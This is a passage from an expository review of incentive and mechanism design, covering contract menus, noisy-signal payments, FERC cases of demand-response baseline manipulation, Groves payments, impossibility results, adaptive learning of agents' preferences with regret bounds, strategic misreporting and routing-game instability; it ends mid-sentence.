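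With m types there are m(m − 1) compatibility constraints, but Ratliff and colleagues describe a condition, single crossing, that reduces the number to 2(m − 1). In the example, it means that each extra unit costs less for a customer with a lower θ. Suppose there is a third type, θ = 3, and the contracts get smaller as θ rises. If type 2 doesn't prefer type 3's contract to its own, the extra payment it receives must cover the cost of the extra units. Those units cost type 1 less, so type 1 also prefers type 2's contract to type 3's. If type 1 prefers its own contract to type 2's, it must also prefer it to type 3's, so the company doesn't need to check that constraint separately.

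The company needs to compare only neighbouring types, in both directions, so 20 types require 38 checks instead of 380. It also needs to check participation only for the highest-cost type, because every other type could take that contract at a lower cost. But this shortcut requires a single ranking of all customers, which generally doesn't exist when households differ both in how much they can cut and in when they can do it.

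Customers may also reveal their preferences by paying for something. Suppose an efficient thermostat costs 100 dollars and is worth 80 dollars to customers who care about the environment and 10 dollars to others. If a company pays customers 50 dollars to join a program but requires them to buy the thermostat, only the environmentally minded will join, because they gain 30 dollars while the others would lose 40. Ratliff and colleagues suggest such a requirement for a company that expects environmentally minded customers to respond best.

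### Paying for a noisy result

When actions are hidden, the designer sees only a signal s(u, z), which depends on the agent's action u and on chance z. The designer announces a payment γ(s), and the agent then picks the u that maximises its expected payoff. The designer must anticipate this response when choosing γ and still leave the agent willing to take part.

Suppose cutting u units costs a customer u²/2, each unit cut is again worth 2 to the company, and the meter shows s = u + z, where z is zero on average. The company pays the customer a + bs. The customer cuts until the next unit would cost b, so it chooses u = b. If the customer doesn't mind risk, the company can set b = 2 and a = −2. The customer then cuts 2 units and the company gains 2 on average, the same as if it could see the action.

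Most people do mind this uncertainty. With b = 2, a heatwave that raises the customer's consumption by one unit costs the customer 2. Suppose the customer regards the uncertainty as a further cost of b²/2. To keep the customer at b = 2, the company would have to drop the fixed charge, and would pay 4 on average for a reduction worth 4. The best linear contract has b = 1 and a = 0, so the customer cuts 1 unit instead of 2 and the company gains 1. A flat payment would remove the customer's risk, but also its reason to cut consumption. Ratliff and colleagues call this the trade-off between incentives and insurance.

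Better measurement eases the trade-off. If a new meter halves the variance of the noise, the cost of uncertainty falls to b²/4, the best rate rises to 4/3 and the company's gain rises from 1 to 4/3. The meter is worth buying if it costs less than 1/3 per customer. The problem is hard outside such simple cases, because the designer's maximisation problem contains the agent's. Economists often replace the agent's problem with the condition that a small change in effort would not benefit the agent, but this is valid only under strong assumptions.

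Individual actions can stay hidden even when the designer measures a group's joint result perfectly. Novikov describes a scheme in which the designer calculates the least costly way for the group to reach a target, then pays each member its cost under that plan if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. Suppose two households must cut 2 units between them, and cutting u units costs a household u²/2. The least costly plan is for each to cut 1 unit, so the designer offers each household 0.5 plus a small bonus. This scheme has two equilibria. If one household cuts 1 unit, the other gains by doing the same. But if one does nothing, the other would have to cut both units, at a cost of 2, to earn little more than 0.5, so it does nothing either. Novikov also reports that colluding members can redistribute the work among themselves without the designer being able to detect it.

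### Inflated baselines

Demand response has both problems. The company can see how much a customer uses, but the baseline is only an estimate of what the customer would have used without the payment. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) splits a measured reduction into a real response to the payment and an error in the baseline. It assumes that customers don't manipulate the baseline, because they can't easily foresee when the company will ask them to cut their use. But in some wholesale markets, large customers could foresee this, since their own offers largely determined which days counted.

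*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, gives a detailed example. In 2007 a paper mill in Lincoln, Maine, joined a programme that set a new participant's baseline from its first five business days. The mill normally generated some of its own electricity and drew about 16 megawatts from the grid. During programme hours on those five days, it turned its generator down and drew about 19 megawatts, which cost it about 10,000 dollars extra.

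The mill then returned to normal operation and offered a reduction on almost every working day until February 2008. It asked the lowest permitted price, 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, so the grid operator nearly always accepted. Days with an accepted offer did not count towards the baseline, which fell only from 19.4 to 17.7 megawatts in six months. The mill received 379,016 dollars without reducing its consumption. FERC ordered it to repay the money with interest and pay a penalty of 5 million dollars. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*, a second Maine mill, Rumford, agreed to repay 2.8 million dollars and pay a 10-million-dollar penalty over similar allegations, which it neither admitted nor denied.

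A much larger case came from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. MISO computed baselines from certain days within the previous 45, and normally left out days on which it had accepted an offer. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde, an industrial gas company, worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. Linde planned its production around this cycle and collected payments for running at the lower level it had already scheduled. From 2020 it also ran equipment solely to raise its baseline, and released the resulting gases into the air.

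Linde agreed to return 48.5 million dollars and pay a penalty of 10.5 million. NIPSCO, the utility that represented it in the market, agreed to return 7.7 million. Both accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. MISO had recovered the payments from other market participants, and NIPSCO had passed its share of those charges on to its retail customers. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, Big River Steel had settled allegations of manipulating MISO's programme a few months earlier.

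Manipulation can also be brief. The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter, describes allegations that Enerwise told the Maryland Stadium Authority to raise its consumption just before an emergency event. Enerwise agreed to give up $20,726 in profits and pay a $780,000 penalty.

The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Electricity Committee* (2025) describes how the company Ketchup Caddy registered customers in a MISO programme without their knowledge and collected payments for the customers' supposed readiness to cut consumption. FERC fined the company $25 million and ordered its co-founder, Philip Mango, to give up $506,502 in profits and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

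These cases don't show how common baseline inflation is, because they include only firms that FERC caught. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (2019) gives some idea of how large it could be when batteries are scheduled by a program that repeatedly plans ahead from forecasts. At one of the payment levels studied, baseline inflation made up 73 percent of a year's apparent reduction, and between 19 and 97 percent in individual months. Automation also makes enforcement harder, because FERC's rule against manipulation requires a culpable state of mind, and a program that only minimises an electricity bill may inflate the baseline without anyone planning it.

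### Remedies for baseline inflation

A penalty deters manipulation only if it is large enough to offset the chance of escaping it. Considering only the financial gain and penalty, and ignoring legal costs and the cost of the wasted electricity, a firm facing Linde's settlement would break even if it expected an 82 percent chance of being caught. With the Lincoln mill's gain and penalty, it would break even at a 7 percent chance.

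Grid operators have therefore also changed the rules. In October 2023, MISO's independent market monitor proposed minimum offer prices and signed statements of expected consumption (RTO Insider, *IMM Presses MISO for New Rules After DR Market Gaming*, 2023). According to the Energy Bar Association, rules that took effect in July 2025 require participants to attest that their reductions are not pre-planned, and allow MISO to audit them. The rules also set a minimum offer price of about 40 dollars. When there are few ordinary days to measure, MISO uses a lower average for the baseline, which directly weakens a strategy like Linde's.

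The minimum price is meant to ensure that MISO rejects some offers, so that ordinary days keep entering the baseline. This works only if the market price often falls below the minimum. The New England programme had a 50-dollar minimum in 2007, but the Lincoln mill's offers still cleared almost every day because market prices were higher.

MISO has also tightened its tests of whether customers can deliver the reductions they register. Stricter rules may drive away honest participants too. A FERC commissioner supported MISO's separate changes to how it credits demand response but warned that parts of them could leave significant resources "effectively benched".

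Another approach is to have customers report their own baselines. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) finds that the company can limit how much customers inflate their baselines through the penalty for deviating from the report and the probability of calling on a customer. In a simplified example, the company pays 1 dollar for each kilowatt-hour below the reported baseline on days when it calls, and on other days charges a penalty for each kilowatt-hour of difference between actual and reported use. If it calls on 5 percent of days, an extra kilowatt-hour in the report earns the customer 5 cents on average. A 6-cent penalty on the other days costs 5.7 cents on average, so exaggerating loses the customer money.

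If the company calls for reductions on half of all days, the same exaggeration earns 50 cents. A very high penalty would not prevent this, because the customer could avoid it by wasting the extra electricity on the other days. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs only 5 cents on average. Self-reporting therefore suits rare emergencies better than programmes like those in Maine and Indiana, where customers sold reductions almost daily. Honest customers whose consumption is hard to predict would also pay penalties. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) cautions that reporting may also be a burden.

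A company could avoid baselines by charging $1.10 per kilowatt-hour at peak times instead of 10 cents. This gives customers the same reason to save as a $1 rebate, but it raises the bills of people who can't cut back, and few of them would volunteer for it.

### Groves payments and what they cannot do

A menu deals with one agent at a time. When several agents have private information and the designer must choose a single outcome x for all of them, it can ask each agent i for its type θ_i and choose the x*(θ) that maximises the sum of the reported values v_i(x, θ_i). To make honesty pay, it charges each agent

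t_i = h_i(θ_{−i}) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*(θ), θ_j),

where θ_{−i} stands for the other agents' reports. Agent i then receives its own value plus everybody else's, minus a term h_i that it can't influence. It wants the designer to maximise the true total, and an honest report makes the designer do so, whatever the others report. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed payments of this kind between 1961 and 1973. They resemble a marginal-cost toll, in that each agent bears the effect of its choice on everyone else.

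Suppose a power shortage means that either a data centre or a factory must shut down for an hour. The data centre would pay up to 400 dollars to keep running, and the factory would lose 300 dollars by shutting down. With both h terms set to zero, the data centre keeps running and pays 300 dollars, the loss it imposes on the factory, while the factory receives 400 dollars, the benefit it provides to the data centre. If the factory claimed a loss of 450 dollars, the designer would keep it running and the factory would miss a gain of 100 dollars. Both do best by reporting truthfully, but the designer pays out 100 dollars more than it collects.

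A cleverer choice of h cannot solve this in general. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents' values can take any form, every efficient mechanism in which honesty is always best uses Groves payments. To balance the budget, the two h terms would have to add up to the gain from the deal in every case. Suppose the factory's loss may be 300 or 500 dollars and the data centre's value 400 or 600. The gains are then:

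| | Data centre's value 400 | Data centre's value 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's loss 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Factory's loss 500 | 0 | 100 |

The data centre's h can depend only on the row, and the factory's only on the column. Both diagonals therefore involve the same four h terms, so their sums would have to be equal for the budget to balance in all four cases. One diagonal adds up to 200 and the other to 300, so no choice of h works.

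The designer can instead require only that honesty be best on average, given what each agent believes about the others. The budget can then balance if each agent pays for its expected effect on the others, but Novikov notes that some agents may then prefer not to take part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller have independent private values spread over overlapping ranges, no mechanism can be efficient and balance its budget while also making honesty best on average and leaving both parties willing to take part.

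The loss may be moderate. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 dollars, the best mechanism arranges a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 250 dollars, yet it achieves about 84 percent of the possible gains. The theorem doesn't apply when a deal is always worthwhile. If the factory never loses more than 350 dollars and the data centre's value is never below 400, a fixed price of 375 meets all four requirements.

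Competition can also reduce the deficit. If two more factories could shut down at losses of 320 and 350 dollars, the original factory would receive 320 dollars instead of 400, and the deficit would fall from 100 dollars to 20.

### When agents carry out the actions themselves

Groves payments suit auctions, where the designer collects bids and then hands over the goods. A road authority can ask drivers how much they value their time, but the drivers still control their own cars. *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents* (Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) lists this lack of direct control as one of three obstacles to using mechanism design in distributed control. The other two are that each agent's costs depend on what the others do, and that the operator may care about something other than the sum of the agents' payoffs.

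One approach adapts the Groves idea by choosing a payment that makes each agent's total cost equal to the operator's cost J, apart from a term based on what would happen if the agent opted out. If J is strictly convex, the agents choose the operator's preferred actions and are willing to take part. But the operator can compute this payment only if it knows the agents' cost functions, and Groves payments are meant for cases where it doesn't. The payments may also be large and uneven. In one example, two agents who both do exactly what the operator wants face different charges.

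If the costs are private, the operator can instead observe the actions and divide its loss among the agents in proportion to the harm each agent's deviation would cause alone. This rule always recovers the operator's loss and charges equally harmful agents equally, but it does not guarantee that agents will choose the right actions or agree to take part.

Ghavidel and colleagues prove that voluntary participation and a balanced budget remain incompatible if each agent's cost depends only on its own action. Such an agent already chooses the action that minimizes its own cost, so the operator must pay it to do anything else and has no one to collect the money from. When agents' costs depend on each other's actions, one agent may gain from a change in another's behaviour and be willing to pay for it.

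*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) describes a mechanism in which each agent requests an amount of a shared resource and proposes a price for it. Each agent's payment depends on everyone's requests and prices. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, at which the allocation is efficient, the payments sum to zero (budget balance) and no agent loses by taking part (participation). This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the mechanism weakens another requirement by letting each agent's best message depend on what the others send, which the agent does not know at the start.

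The agents therefore have to find the equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their messages. Garjani and colleagues prove that their procedure converges even when agents have only random samples of their own satisfaction, and test it on a model of electric-vehicle traffic in Sioux Falls. But they guarantee a balanced budget and voluntary participation only at the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that agents follow the procedure, but a far-sighted agent might send misleading messages early on to influence the others.

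Physical dynamics also make incentives harder to design, because an action now changes what agents will want later. Suppose a household switches off its air conditioning at five o'clock and saves 3 kilowatt-hours, then uses 2 extra at seven to cool the house again. A payment based on the first hour rewards a saving of 3, but the household has saved only 1 over the evening. If the grid is also short of power at seven, the power company has paid for a reduction that made the later shortage worse. To base the payment on the whole effect, the company would need to know how fast the house warms up and how much discomfort the household will accept, and the household has reason to misreport both.

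## Learning preferences from responses to past payments

A designer that deals with the same agents many times can infer their preferences from how they respond to payments, rather than from a single choice from a menu of contracts. It offers a payment rule, observes what the agents do, updates its estimate of their preferences, and offers a new rule based on that estimate. Control theorists call this adaptive incentive design, after adaptive control, in which a controller estimates the unknown properties of a machine while running it.

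Suppose an agent is paid an amount a for each unit of u and bears a cost of (u − b)²/(2c). It raises u until the next unit would cost it a, so it chooses u = b + ca. The agent would choose u = b without payment, and c measures how strongly it responds to payment. The designer wants u = 2 but doesn't know b or c.

If the designer offers a = 1 and the agent chooses 1.5, the agent may have b = 0.5 and c = 1, or it may have b = 1 and c = 0.5. Repeating the offer doesn't show which, because both agents would choose 1.5 every time. An offer of 1.5 distinguishes them, since the first agent chooses 2 and the second 1.75. The designer needs to know which agent it faces, because the first reaches u = 2 at a = 1.5 and the second only at a = 2.

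### Estimating and steering at the same time

Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, turned this loop into an algorithm for many agents. They assume that each agent i's cost is θ_i1·φ_1(x) + … + θ_im·φ_m(x), where x lists everyone's actions. The designer knows the functions φ but can infer the weights θ only from the agent's behaviour. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's marginal cost and marginal payment cancel out. The designer can calculate the marginal payment because it wrote the payment rule, so each response gives it one linear equation, y = ξ·θ, in which only θ is unknown.

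Each round has three steps:

1. The designer announces the payments and observes the actions.
2. It compares y with its prediction ξ·θ̂, where θ̂ is its current estimate, and changes the estimate to θ̂ + ηξ(y − ξ·θ̂). The step size η determines how far the estimate moves.
3. It chooses payments that would make the target an equilibrium if the new estimate were correct, and that pay the intended amount there.

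If step 2 leads to an estimate that the designer has already ruled out, it moves to an admissible one nearby.

As an example, suppose the designer predicts u directly for the single agent above, which keeps the arithmetic simple and gives ξ = (1, a). The agent's true values are b = 0.5 and c = 1, the designer's initial estimates are b = 1 and c = 0.5, and η = 0.2.

| Round | Estimate of b | Estimate of c | Offer a | Response u |
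|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

By the fourth round the agent does what the designer wants, although the estimates are still far from 0.5 and 1. The estimates will not improve, because the offer has settled at 1.5 and the designer's prediction for that offer is now correct. The error matters only if the target changes. For example, a designer that next wanted u = 3 would offer about 3.08 and get u = 3.58.

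Ratliff and Fiez prove that the prediction error goes to zero if there is no noise and the step size is small enough. If the agents adjust their actions by a fixed rule whose form the designer knows, their actions then also reach the target, even if the estimates are wrong. If the agents play a Nash equilibrium, they prove only that the equilibrium is close to the target once the estimates are close to the true values. The estimates converge exponentially fast under a condition called persistent excitation.

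### Why the offers have to vary

Persistent excitation means that the data keep varying enough to reveal every unknown weight. Control theorists usually check it by summing the matrices ξξᵀ over a window of rounds. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum must exceed a fixed positive number in every such window. Ratliff and Fiez state the condition for each observation separately, and a single number u can satisfy that version only if there is one unknown weight.

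In the example, two rounds at a = 1 give a smallest eigenvalue of 0, because raising b and lowering c by the same amount leaves both predictions unchanged. Offers of 1 and 1.5 give about 0.05, and offers of 0 and 2 give about 0.76. The difference matters when responses are noisy. If each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of c has a standard deviation of 0.28 with offers of 1 and 1.5, and 0.07 with offers of 0 and 2. But offers of 0 and 2 also take the agent further from u = 2 while the designer is learning.

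The designer can't easily guarantee this condition in advance, because ξ depends on what the agents do. In one of Ratliff and Fiez's simulations, two players each choose an angle, and each wants to be near zero but far from the other. The estimate for one player appeared to stop short of the true value because the responses no longer carried enough information. When the designer also penalised large payments, the estimates converged, but the smaller payments left a second stable equilibrium, so the players could settle away from the target.

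In another simulation, a regulator steers two competing firms towards prices of 5 and 7. The prices reached these targets almost at once, but the estimates took much longer, as in the table above. Larger random shifts in demand sped up the learning. The prices reached the targets even when the regulator assumed the wrong functions for the firms' behaviour, so a designer with one fixed target may not need an accurate model.

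Ratliff and Fiez prove a weaker result when the observations are noisy. The average squared prediction error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest possible value. They leave open whether the estimates converge to the true weights.

### Limiting the loss while learning

A proof of convergence also doesn't show how much the designer loses while learning the agents' preferences. Three papers from 2026 therefore bound the designer's regret, which is its loss compared with a designer that knows those preferences from the start.

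Such a designer has to balance the loss from testing against the loss from remaining errors. Suppose each test round adds 1 to the total loss, and after n tests the remaining error adds 1/n in every other round. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is about 1,010 with either 10 tests, when nearly all of it comes from errors, or 1,000 tests, when nearly all of it comes from testing. The total is smallest, about 200, with 100 tests, the square root of 10,000. Persistent excitation would require testing at a constant rate forever, so the total loss would grow in proportion to time.

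In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study agents whose costs don't depend on each other, such as households that schedule their own electricity use. Each agent's cost is a convex polynomial with unknown coefficients, and each agent responds immediately to a price per unit. The loss in each round is the squared distance between the agents' actions and the target.

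The policy alternates between testing prices and using what it has learned, with tests becoming rarer but never stopping. For each agent, the designer compares a measure of the information collected so far with a threshold, t^γ log t, that grows more slowly than the number of rounds t. If the measure is below the threshold, the designer draws a price at random from a normal distribution and updates its estimate. Otherwise, it charges the price that would be right if its estimate were correct and does not update the estimate.

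The estimates then converge to the true coefficients with probability one, and regret grows no faster than t^γ log t, where the proof allows γ as low as 2/3. With γ = 2/3, and ignoring the logarithm, the designer needs eight times as many rounds to halve the bound on its average loss.

In 100 simulated runs with three agents, the errors and losses fell at about the predicted rates. But when the random prices varied little, the average loss hardly fell throughout the simulation. The bound applies only to the long run, so a designer with a two-year pilot can't use it to decide how widely to vary prices. The treatment of noise is also narrow, because it assumes that the agents respond exactly to the price and that the only errors are in the record of prices the designer learns from, as might happen if a separate statistical agency did the estimating.

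### Agents who affect each other

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) relax both assumptions in a second paper, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*. Each agent's cost can depend on the others' actions, under a convexity condition that ensures a single Nash equilibrium, which the agents play in every round. The designer's cost may include its payments, and the loss is the squared gap between that cost and its lowest possible value.

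They first show that straight-line payment rules are enough. Among convex rules that depend only on an agent's own action and achieve the target, the straight line charges the agent the least or pays it the most at every action. Similarly, in the earlier example, subtracting (u − 2)² from the payment left a misjudged agent worse off than the straight line did.

A similar switching policy then keeps regret below a multiple of t^½ log t, so four times as many rounds roughly halve the bound on the average loss. But the loss is the square of the gap, so the bound implies only that the average gap falls roughly as t^(−¼), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

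Noise in the agents' responses causes a bias that more data do not remove. Suppose the agent with b = 0.5 and c = 1 is sometimes distracted, so its response is u = 0.5 + a + v, where v is random with variance 0.25. The designer varies a around zero with variance 1 and fits a line that gives a as a function of u, as the equilibrium condition suggests. The slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 instead of 1. The designer therefore concludes that c is 1.25 and offers a = 1.2 to reach u = 2, but the average response is u = 1.7.

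With one agent and a linear response, the designer could avoid this bias by fitting u as a function of a. That is harder in a nonlinear game, so Vasileiou and colleagues have the designer make each test offer three times. The designer uses one response to check that the agents are not near the limits of what they can do, and combines the other two to cancel the bias, which works because their random disturbances are unrelated. The regret bound keeps the same form, but regret is now measured against a fully informed designer that faces the same disturbances. The method requires the disturbances to be bounded and independent across the three repetitions, and a heatwave that lasted through all three would violate the independence requirement.

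Vasileiou and colleagues also test what happens when the designer's model is wrong, by fitting polynomials to costs that contain sines and cosines. The payments come close to the right ones, but the error levels off above zero, and more rounds can't remove it because it comes from the form of the model.

### A changing state

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a state that carries over from one period to the next, such as the stock of pollution in a sea. The state follows a linear equation, and all costs are quadratic. At the start of each season, the designer announces payments for every period in it, and the agents commit to plans for the whole season that form a Nash equilibrium. The designer doesn't know the agents' costs or the state each would prefer. It knows how the state evolves and how noisy its measurements are,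 and it uses the noise level to correct the same kind of bias.

Here the designer adds a small random change to the payments in every season instead of running separate test rounds. The size of the change shrinks as h^(−γ), where h is the season number. With n state variables, the best choice is γ = 1/(4n + 2). The bound on the average excess social cost after H seasons then falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)).

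With two state variables, halving this bound takes 32 times as many seasons, and with ten it takes about two million times as many. A designer that knew the agents' costs could make the payments sum to exactly zero. While the designer is still learning those costs, the payments don't balance, and halving the bound on the average imbalance takes about a thousand times as many seasons with two state variables. Actual losses may fall much faster than these upper bounds, but the bounds give little assurance in a problem like the simulated one, where a season is a month.

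In that simulation, three countries pollute two bodies of water. Zhang and colleagues compare their method, which makes random changes to the payments to learn the countries' preferences, with one that repeatedly estimates those preferences without such changes. The second method's estimates stop improving at a much larger error. However, the comparison covers only the estimates, and Zhang and colleagues report regret and budget imbalance only for their own method. As the table above shows, a designer can reach its target with poor estimates, so the simulation doesn't show that the random changes lowered social cost. The random changes also shrank slowly, by less than a fifth over the first thousand seasons.

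None of the three papers lets agents leave. This is a serious omission for a method that sets prices at random, because a customer may quit after one very bad offer. The two switching policies draw test prices from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so a real regulator would have to cap them. In these papers, agents also reach their best response or equilibrium at once, whereas real agents may still be adjusting when the next offer arrives.

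### Learning without a formula for preferences

Designers can also set incentives without a formula for the agent's cost. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) treat the agent as choosing from a finite list of actions, each with an average reward that neither the agent nor the designer knows at first. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem. The designer attaches a bonus to each action and sees which one the agent picks, but never sees the agent's reward. For example, the designer could be a utility that pays a company to reserve battery storage for the grid.

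The designer learns something about the difference between rewards from each choice. If a driver chooses the airport when the city centre carries a 4-dollar bonus, but chooses the centre when the bonus is 6 dollars, the airport is worth between 4 and 6 dollars more to that driver. The designer can never learn the rewards themselves, because adding the same amount to all of them would leave every choice unchanged.

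The agent is still learning, so some of its choices are mistakes. Dogan and colleagues therefore look for the rewards under which the agent's past choices fall short of the best available ones by the smallest total amount. The designer sometimes sets bonuses at random to learn more, and otherwise uses the bonuses that look best. Its average regret, measured against a designer that knows all the average rewards, goes to zero.

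Their main assumption is that the agent's chance of making a mistake falls at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a logarithmic factor. The agent may otherwise use any algorithm, and they prove that a simple learning agent satisfies the assumption. This assumption is much weaker than requiring a convex polynomial cost and an immediate best response.

This generality requires more trials. Dogan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a random set of bonuses exposes a wrong estimate. The bound falls by more than half with each action added to the list, so ten more actions reduce it by a factor of more than a thousand. The actual chance may be higher. By comparison, a designer that knows the formula u = b + ca needs only two different offers if there is no noise.

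A formula saves fewer trials when many agents affect each other. In the second paper by Vasileiou and colleagues, three agents with quadratic marginal costs have 10 unknown weights each, or 30 in total. Twenty such agents would have 231 each, or 4,620 in total. If the 20 agents did not affect each other, three weights each would be enough. So the main saving comes from knowing who affects whom, which a designer can often work out before making any offers.

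A model also lets the designer predict responses to untried offers, but these predictions are the most likely to be wrong. If the agent in the first example physically can't raise u above 1.9, its responses to offers of 0.5 and 1 still fit a straight line perfectly, and the designer wrongly concludes that an offer of 1.5 will bring u = 2. A sensible compromise is to start with a formula and keep comparing its predictions with the responses. If the errors do not shrink towards the level of the noise, the designer should try a richer formula or fall back on trial and error.

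### Agents who respond falsely

All the guarantees above assume that an agent doesn't choose its response in order to influence later offers. This assumption may be false if the agent expects the designer to learn from its behaviour.

The designer has seen the earlier agent, with b = 0.5 and c = 1, choose 1.5 at a = 1. The designer now offers a = 1.5 as a final test, then fixes the price permanently. If the agent responds honestly, it chooses 2 and the price stays at 1.5. In each round the agent then receives 3 and bears a cost of 1.125, which leaves it 1.875.

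Suppose the agent chooses 1.75 in the test instead. This lowers its gain in that round by only 0.03, because the gain changes little near the best action. The designer concludes that b = 1 and c = 0.5, and fixes the price at 2. The agent now chooses 2.5, receives 5 and bears a cost of 2, so in every later round it is 1.125 better off than if it had been honest. The designer pays 5 instead of 3 and misses its target by 0.5 in each of these rounds. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

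An agent can use the same trick against the switching policies because they update their estimates only in test rounds. It can lie in those rounds and respond honestly in the others. As the tests become rarer, the agent loses less and less from lying compared with what it gains. Linde's inflated baseline worked in a similar way.

How much the agent gains by lying depends on the form of the payment. Ratliff and Fiez's rule fixes the total payment at the target and uses the estimate only to set the slope. If the agent above receives 3 for u = 2 whatever the slope, the same lie earns it 0.125 per round instead of 1.125. But the designer must then know in advance that 3 is enough to keep the agent in the scheme, and trying to learn this from the agent gives the agent another reason to mislead the designer.

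### What is proved about patient agents

The clearest results concern a seller who offers the same buyer an item in every round and sets the price based on the buyer's past answers. The buyer can refuse a good price to get a better one later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that the seller's regret is at least proportional to the sum of the weights the buyer gives to each round. If the buyer cares equally about all rounds, this sum is the number of rounds, and no pricing method can bring the average regret to zero.

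The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the lower bound as one twelfth of the sum of the buyer's weights on the rounds, for at least one distribution of the buyer's values. If the buyer gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, starting from 1, the weights never add up to more than 10, so the bound stays below 1 however many rounds there are. If the buyer instead gives each of 10,000 rounds a weight of 1, the bound is about 833.

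Regret therefore depends heavily on whether the buyer is impatient. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports the known results for a buyer whose value for the item never changes. Over T rounds, regret is proportional to T if the buyer doesn't discount the future, but the best methods keep it to a multiple of log log T if the buyer discounts at all. For a million rounds, log log T is below 3.

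The seller can get honest answers by drawing prices at random and ignoring the buyer's responses, since the buyer then gains nothing by lying. Once the seller uses those responses to set later prices, the buyer may have a reason to lie. If the buyer is impatient, the seller can limit the number of lies by testing random prices. Each lie loses the buyer the difference between the price and what the good is worth to them. Discounting limits what the buyer can gain later, so lying is worthwhile only when the price is close to that value, and few random prices are.

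Delay works for the same reason. If the agent in the example values each round at 0.9 times the previous one, it no longer gains from lying once the designer waits about 56 rounds before changing the price. At 0.99 the designer would have to wait about 815 rounds, and no delay deters an agent that doesn't discount future rounds. Long delays also hurt the designer, because it has to keep using a price it already knows is wrong.

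Selling at a posted price is a special case of incentive design, so no method can guarantee vanishing average regret against every patient agent. A method may still succeed in a narrower problem, and researchers have begun to study when this is possible. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) starts from an earlier result for a designer that first tests and then commits. The designer's regret grows as √T against an agent that cares only about the current round, but an agent that plans ahead may benefit from responses that make this regret grow in proportion to T. The paper gives the agent a limited budget for departing from its honest response, and examines budgets from zero to an amount proportional to T.

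*Learning to Lead* (2025) considers an agent whose discount factor the designer doesn't know and whose rewards the designer never sees. The agent can misreport its type and choose misleading actions. The paper proposes designing the mechanism so that the agent does best by reporting as if only the current round mattered.

Bandit methods assume less about preferences but still have the problem. Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent neither knows nor tries to learn the designer's model. They also assume that the agent's mistakes become rare, which would be false if the agent deliberately chose the wrong action in a fixed share of rounds.

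A designer with many similar customers can instead set one price from their average response. With 1,000 customers, one customer that lowers its test response by 0.25 lowers the average by only 0.00025, so it has little to gain. This protection is lost if the customers coordinate or if the designer sets a separate price for each customer, as the first switching policy does.

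## Setting prices while the agents are still learning

Most schemes for learning agents' preferences assume that agents reach their best response or equilibrium before the next offer arrives. Drivers may take weeks to change their routes in response to a new toll, so an authority that counts traffic too early measures habits formed under the old one. Some populations never settle at all.

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies two roads whose delays are proportional to traffic. Each day, drivers shift towards the road that was faster the day before, following a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights. If a share x of drivers used the first road and its equilibrium share is b, the odds x/(1 − x) change overnight by a factor of exp(−a(x − b)). The parameter a grows with the number of drivers and how fast they learn.

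With b = 0.5 and a = 4, a share of 60 percent falls to 50 percent the next day and stays there. With a = 10, the share goes from 60 percent to 36, 70, 24 and 81 percent, and eventually alternates between about 14 and 86 percent. Average travel time is then about 50 percent above its minimum. The equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split. As a grows further, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other the next, and travel time approaches twice the minimum. If the equilibrium split is uneven, a large enough value of a makes the daily traffic chaotic.

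The price of anarchy in this game is 1, because its only equilibrium already has the lowest social cost. When the equilibrium split is even, a fixed toll can stabilize the traffic only by making the split uneven. With a = 10, a toll that moves b from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the stability limit from 8 to about 10.7, which makes the equilibrium stable but puts its travel time 25 percent above the minimum. The average split over many days equals the equilibrium split exactly, so an authority that looked only at monthly counts would miss the swings. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proves similar instability for a much larger class of learning rules. It also presents games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so the outcome depends on where the traffic starts.

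### Prices that follow the externality

Where agents do settle, the designer can adjust prices along with them instead of computing the equilibrium in advance. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, describe a pair of coupled updates:

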